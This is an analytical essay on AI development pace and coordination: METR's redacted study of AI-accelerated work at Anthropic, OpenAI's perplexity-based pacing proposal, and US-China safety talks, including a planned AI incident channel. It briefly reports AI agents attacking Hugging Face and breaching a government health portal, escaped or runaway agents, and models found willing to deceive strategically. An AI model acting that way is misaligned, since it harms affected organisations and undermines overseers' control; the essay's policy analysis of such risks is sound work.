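METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the removals meant the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

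McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The concern is reasonable, since a method that doubles one lab's speed could also speed up its rivals. But Anthropic can use the same reasoning to withhold the evidence outsiders most need to judge how dangerous its progress is.

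METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and published its conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The baseline for that threshold is the pace of 2018 to 2024, while METR's comparison begins in March 2024, so a doubling in METR's study doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic has crossed it. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

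#### Why the study doesn't show that the pledge failed

The study mostly measures what happened before Amodei called for a slowdown, since only about seven weeks of the year ending on 29 October came after his essay. It is therefore weak evidence that his company did the opposite of what he called for.

Suppose Anthropic worked at twice its old rate for the first 45 weeks of that year and returned to its old rate on the day of the essay. Its average speed over the year would be:

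(45 × 2 + 7 × 1) / 52 = 1.87 times the old rate

METR's interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide for the study to distinguish 1.87 from 2. Even a complete return to the old pace would have been barely detectable.

The study's three recent unreleased models also predate most of the period after the pledge. One finished training in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. Anthropic would have planned all three, or at least begun preparing them, before the essay.

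Anthropic might also have gone even faster without the pledge, because its AI tools kept improving. Comparing Anthropic with a lab that hadn't endorsed pacing could test this, but nobody has published a similar study of such a lab.

The study supports one of Amodei's reasons for writing the essay, that AI had begun to speed up its own development. It also shows that Anthropic is progressing at twice its pace of two years ago. Even if the company's six-week delay to its next model stopped all progress during that time, which it almost certainly won't, the average over a year would be about 1.8 times the old pace. A modest delay can still give safety researchers more time.

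### Releases since September

Counting releases gives a different impression of who slowed down. The main launches in the weeks around the essay were:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, for selected customers at first | OpenAI |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
| By 29 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic |
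| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access | Google |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic |

The September dates come from news reports from the time, such as Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

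Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within about two weeks. This doesn't mean OpenAI had more restraint, because it held back Astra over how that model behaved. Labs also usually finish training a model well before its release, so the release of Opus 5.5 is little evidence of what Anthropic decided after the essay. The pledges didn't stop leading labs from launching new models, though Amodei had said that progress would "still seem fast".

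### Perplexity as a shared measure of pace

Labs that agree to limit their speed need a way to measure it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published some of OpenAI's internal figures to start the discussion.

A language model reads text in tokens, or short pieces, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

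log-perplexity = the average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always narrows the next token to ten equally likely options has a perplexity of 10, and one that always predicts the next token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better. The table uses OpenAI's published figures, with perplexities calculated on the usual assumption of natural logarithms.

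| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next range | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

These scores come from tests on OpenAI's internal code, which is fairly predictable. Small drops in the score have accompanied large gains in ability, and nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score.

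In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki suggests that labs agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not train beyond it until they reach a specific safety milestone. One such milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. They would then set the next limit in the same way. This is close to the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms advance only as fast as a safety threshold rises.

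Pachocki expects that AI could produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, as early as 2027. He doubts that safety research would keep up. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's own scores in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. METR attributed the larger share of the improvement at Anthropic to AI. The two accounts could both be right, because the companies may differ and METR measured test performance as well as the results of pretraining.

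#### What perplexity misses

Perplexity mostly doesn't reflect what a model gains from training after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress during that time. Perplexity could therefore serve as one limit among several, but a lab that faced only this limit could shift its effort to later training.

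Labs are also hard to compare because they train on different data, divide text into tokens differently and test on different material. A lab could look better or worse depending only on how closely its test text resembled its model's training data. Scores also can't fall to zero, because some text is impossible to predict. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near it a small improvement would mean a larger gain in ability.

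Microsoft has shown that labs can overcome part of the comparison problem. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, supported the proposal and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, measured on the same data as OpenAI's models, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). This is a clear example of matching, because a rival disclosed the same kind of number shortly after OpenAI did. Microsoft hadn't signed the White House Accord, so the Accord doesn't explain its disclosure. But Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI, and other labs may be less willing to exchange test data.

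Publishing the figures put OpenAI at a disadvantage by giving competitors a better idea of its progress. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thanked the company and said it had shared more than Anthropic. But publishing past scores doesn't commit OpenAI to slow down, and under the proposal, labs would still have to negotiate the first limit.

Labs would also have to trust one another's figures. A lab could report the score of a model it had already released while training a much better one in private. Embedded evaluators could check for this, but only if they had access to every large training run and were allowed to publish the scores. The first phase of METR's alignment assessment at OpenAI covers a single run, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's study of the company's speed.

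## Safety claims between the United States and China

Rival labs can let the same outside evaluators test their models, but the United States and China have no evaluator that both would trust with their most advanced models. Each government therefore has to judge the other's safety measures largely from public statements.

### Would China exploit a slowdown?

People who want the United States to hold back argue that if American labs visibly slowed down, the Chinese government would have less reason to fear a sudden American advantage and could more safely slow its own labs. Opponents expect China to exploit the restraint and take the lead.

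Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, is one of the opponents. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank. President Trump, who rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown that month, has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.)

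Nobody has tested Bessent's prediction, because Washington doesn't appear to have publicly offered Beijing a slowdown that would bind both countries. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration should at least raise the subject, but concedes that nobody knows how either government would respond.

The disagreement is partly about what the winner would gain. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a common view in Washington that whoever first builds something like human-level AI wins, because they can use the lead for strategic gain. If so, even a short slowdown could be very damaging. If the country in second place could catch up a few months later without lasting harm, a slowdown would do much less damage.

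It also matters how dangerous each government thinks AI is. The Future of Life Institute argues that if an AI race might kill everyone, the United States may do better to seek global limits, and that China will probably see that limits serve its interests too. This argument is weaker if Chinese leaders think such a disaster is unlikely, because they would then see an American slowdown mainly as an opportunity.

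Amodei accepts part of both views. The last step of his September plan is for democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. But his company, Anthropic, also wants to keep China behind. It argues in a 2026 paper that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

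These positions are consistent if a lead gives developers time to work on safety. Suppose American labs are nine months ahead. They could work at half speed for 18 months before Chinese labs at full speed caught up. If chip controls held the Chinese labs to three quarters of full speed, the American slowdown could last three years. But the same controls may lead Beijing to suspect that American talk of safety is another way to hold China back.

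The debate inside the Chinese government is harder to follow. According to state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi Jinping told Trump in November that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. But after the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that China wanted to extend the trade truce, gain time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. A government with those aims would welcome AI talks even if it had no intention of slowing down.

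### Human control of weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment in its 2022 nuclear strategy, and in May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to do the same. Of all the measures the two countries have taken, this is the most plausible example of one matching the other, because China publicly accepted a limit that the United States had announced first.

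The agreement probably changed little in practice. American policy stayed the same, and outsiders can't tell whether China had ever planned to automate a launch decision. Xi also had a domestic reason to agree, since a leader who wants firm control of his nuclear forces has little to gain by handing it to a machine. If he already intended to keep humans in charge of launches, he gave up almost nothing by agreeing.

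Trump and Xi may have gone further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

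The Trump administration hasn't explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation is enough, an officer could approve an attack in the morning and let AI choose hundreds of targets during the day. Even requiring approval for each strike might achieve little in a fast-moving war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

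TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. The Pentagon could write the rule into its directive on autonomous weapons, which Trump ordered it to update in June. Outsiders could then check later American policy against the rule, but they still couldn't check what happens in combat.

### Promises by Chinese developers

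Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance.

The companies signed publicly, but there is little evidence that signing changed how they work. None of the three Seoul signatories had published the promised safety policy by late 2025, and Z.ai and DeepSeek still had none the following July. The companies may do safety work that they don't publish, but foreign governments can't see that work and so can't be reassured by it.

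State-backed researchers have published more. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 language models for seven kinds of frontier risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them, and warning signs that several would deceive people strategically. Foreign researchers can run similar tests on any model they can download, so this is one of the few Chinese safety measures they can partly check. But the lab doesn't decide when companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models.

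Chinese officials are also paying more attention to the most powerful systems. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has a framework with a separate tier for them, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. In June 2026, members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill with a comparable threshold. GCSP thinks both countries could define these systems as models that take roughly 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations to train and are far more capable than earlier ones.

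The two governments would have to keep revising that range as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take about 4 × 10^25 in three years, which is below the range.

The timing doesn't show that American safeguards caused these Chinese measures. China has required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023, largely to control political content, so its officials already had a system for reviewing models. The Shanghai AI Lab's tests cover many of the dangers in Western safety policies, which suggests that Western research influenced them. But Chinese researchers can borrow a testing method without any Chinese company agreeing to withhold a model.

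### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments came closest to building a safeguard together in September 2026, when they agreed to warn each other about AI incidents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September | The two governments hold their first AI dialogue, during trade talks |
| 25–26 September | They announce a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
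| 16 November | The US Commerce Department tightens limits on China's access to advanced chips |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 20 November | Trump announces "joint guardrails" |
| 27 November | Reported date for the next AI dialogue |
| 14–15 December | Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and China's State Council describing the September agreement in almost the same words. They differed over the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but Beijing kept using "artificial intelligence" and said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

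The summer's incidents explain the planned hotline between the United States and China better than any safeguard does. Bessent named runaway agents among the main risks when he described it on 21 September, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so there was a real danger that an incident would cross a border.

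#### What a working channel would need

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, described the steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents justify an alert, and probably assign technical staff to send and receive them.

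The governments could set that threshold in several ways. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country could trigger an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, the governments would share fewer secrets but might give no warning until the damage was done.

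Chinese officials seem to have similar questions. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that the November talks could settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a country fails to report one. People involved in the Chinese negotiations said the governments had left the specifics for November because they were short of time, according to the post, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*.

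Even a well-designed channel depends on how quickly a company understands its own incident. OpenAI didn't realise until a week after the Hugging Face attack that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company, Washington might have had nothing useful to tell Beijing for that week. It could have denied ordering the attack, but a government that had ordered one would say the same.

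A call also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

#### What has come of it

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that, two months after the announcement, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Shenzhen summit produced no public answer to either question. Trump announced the "joint guardrails" the day after meeting Xi, but gave no details of what they would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

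The announcement was still a change for Trump. In September, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He may have been responding to Xi, but he also had domestic reasons. KJZZ mentions growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

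UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December, and no alert sent through the channel has become public. The two governments have changed what they discuss but haven't yet shown that they handle AI incidents differently.

Once the channel works, each government could partly check whether the other reports incidents. Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese lab broke into an American hospital's computers and American officials traced it to the lab. They would know whether Beijing had warned them. If they hadn't found an incident themselves, they would learn much less from Beijing's silence.

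### A test that a rival can't watch

Bessent expected the November talks to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a requirement could make both countries safer, but neither could easily tell whether the other was enforcing it.

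Suppose China announces that every advanced model must pass a test for dangerous cyber abilities before release. American officials could read the rule and see which models came out, but not whether a regulator had made the test easy or quietly excused a favoured company. A lab could also use an untested model internally or give it to the military without releasing it.

Suppose American analysts start out thinking that China is as likely to enforce the rule as not. A government that meant to enforce it would announce it 90% of the time, and one that didn't would announce it 80% of the time, because announcements are cheap. After the announcement, the chance that China will enforce the rule is:

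(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The announcement raises the analysts' confidence only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose that outside inspectors visit the test centre, and that a government enforcing the rule would pass their inspection 90% of the time and one not enforcing it would pass 20% of the time. If China passes, the analysts' confidence rises to about 84%.

Beijing has the same problem with American safeguards. In early December, companies that had signed the White House Accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* (2026). Chinese officials may learn the auditors' names but won't be able to watch the audits.

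Some evidence is available without inspectors. Chinese companies let anyone download many of their models, so American testers can run a similar test. If a released model clearly fails, China's regulator probably didn't enforce the rule. If it passes, the company may have tested it carefully, or the model may not be very dangerous. Testers can't use this method on models that a company keeps private, as American companies do with most of their best ones.

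A limit on training would be easier to monitor than a test, because large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips to check compliance. American export records would cover only part of China's supply, so inspectors would need another way to find chips made in China. Bessent says China is ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may legally buy while it tries to build its own.

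### Secrecy about capability

Inspectors who can confirm that a lab tested a model properly may also learn how the lab built it, so each government is wary of letting the other's inspectors in. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (May 2026) reported that a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. Officials who believe the accusation are unlikely to invite Chinese experts into an American lab.

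Incident alerts have a smaller version of the same problem, because a warning that an agent has escaped also reveals what it can do. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. They could limit an alert to the computers at risk and the steps needed to stop the agent, without describing the model's design.

Secrecy also makes it hard to know how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips, but two security evaluations in June reportedly found that Chinese models matched the best American ones on cybersecurity. American officials may refuse a slowdown that would preserve their lead if they overestimate China, as they did the Soviet missile force in the late 1950s, or accept one that loses it if they underestimate China.

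More openness could, however, make an agreement less likely. Chan told The Straits Times in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve AI discussions. If new evidence showed that China had caught up, Trump might be less willing to talk. As in the race models, the effect of openness depends on what each side learns and whether it still has time to respond.

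### Are these measures stabilising?

These measures do not make the race more stable, because they do not limit how fast either country develops AI, and each still gains as much as before by moving faster. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent through overseas data centres. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

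The incident channel could still make a crisis less dangerous. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick warning with technical details could give Chinese officials a reason to wait. The channel could help even if neither country slows down or believes the other's broader promises about safety, but neither government has shown publicly that a working channel exists.

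More ambitious agreements look unlikely soon. Chan calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow. He sees cooperation as harder because China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up.

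Even the modest measures depend on the two countries' relations outside AI. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and Washington already accuses Beijing of breaking a promise to ease supplies of rare earth minerals, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could collapse too, and each government would be more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.
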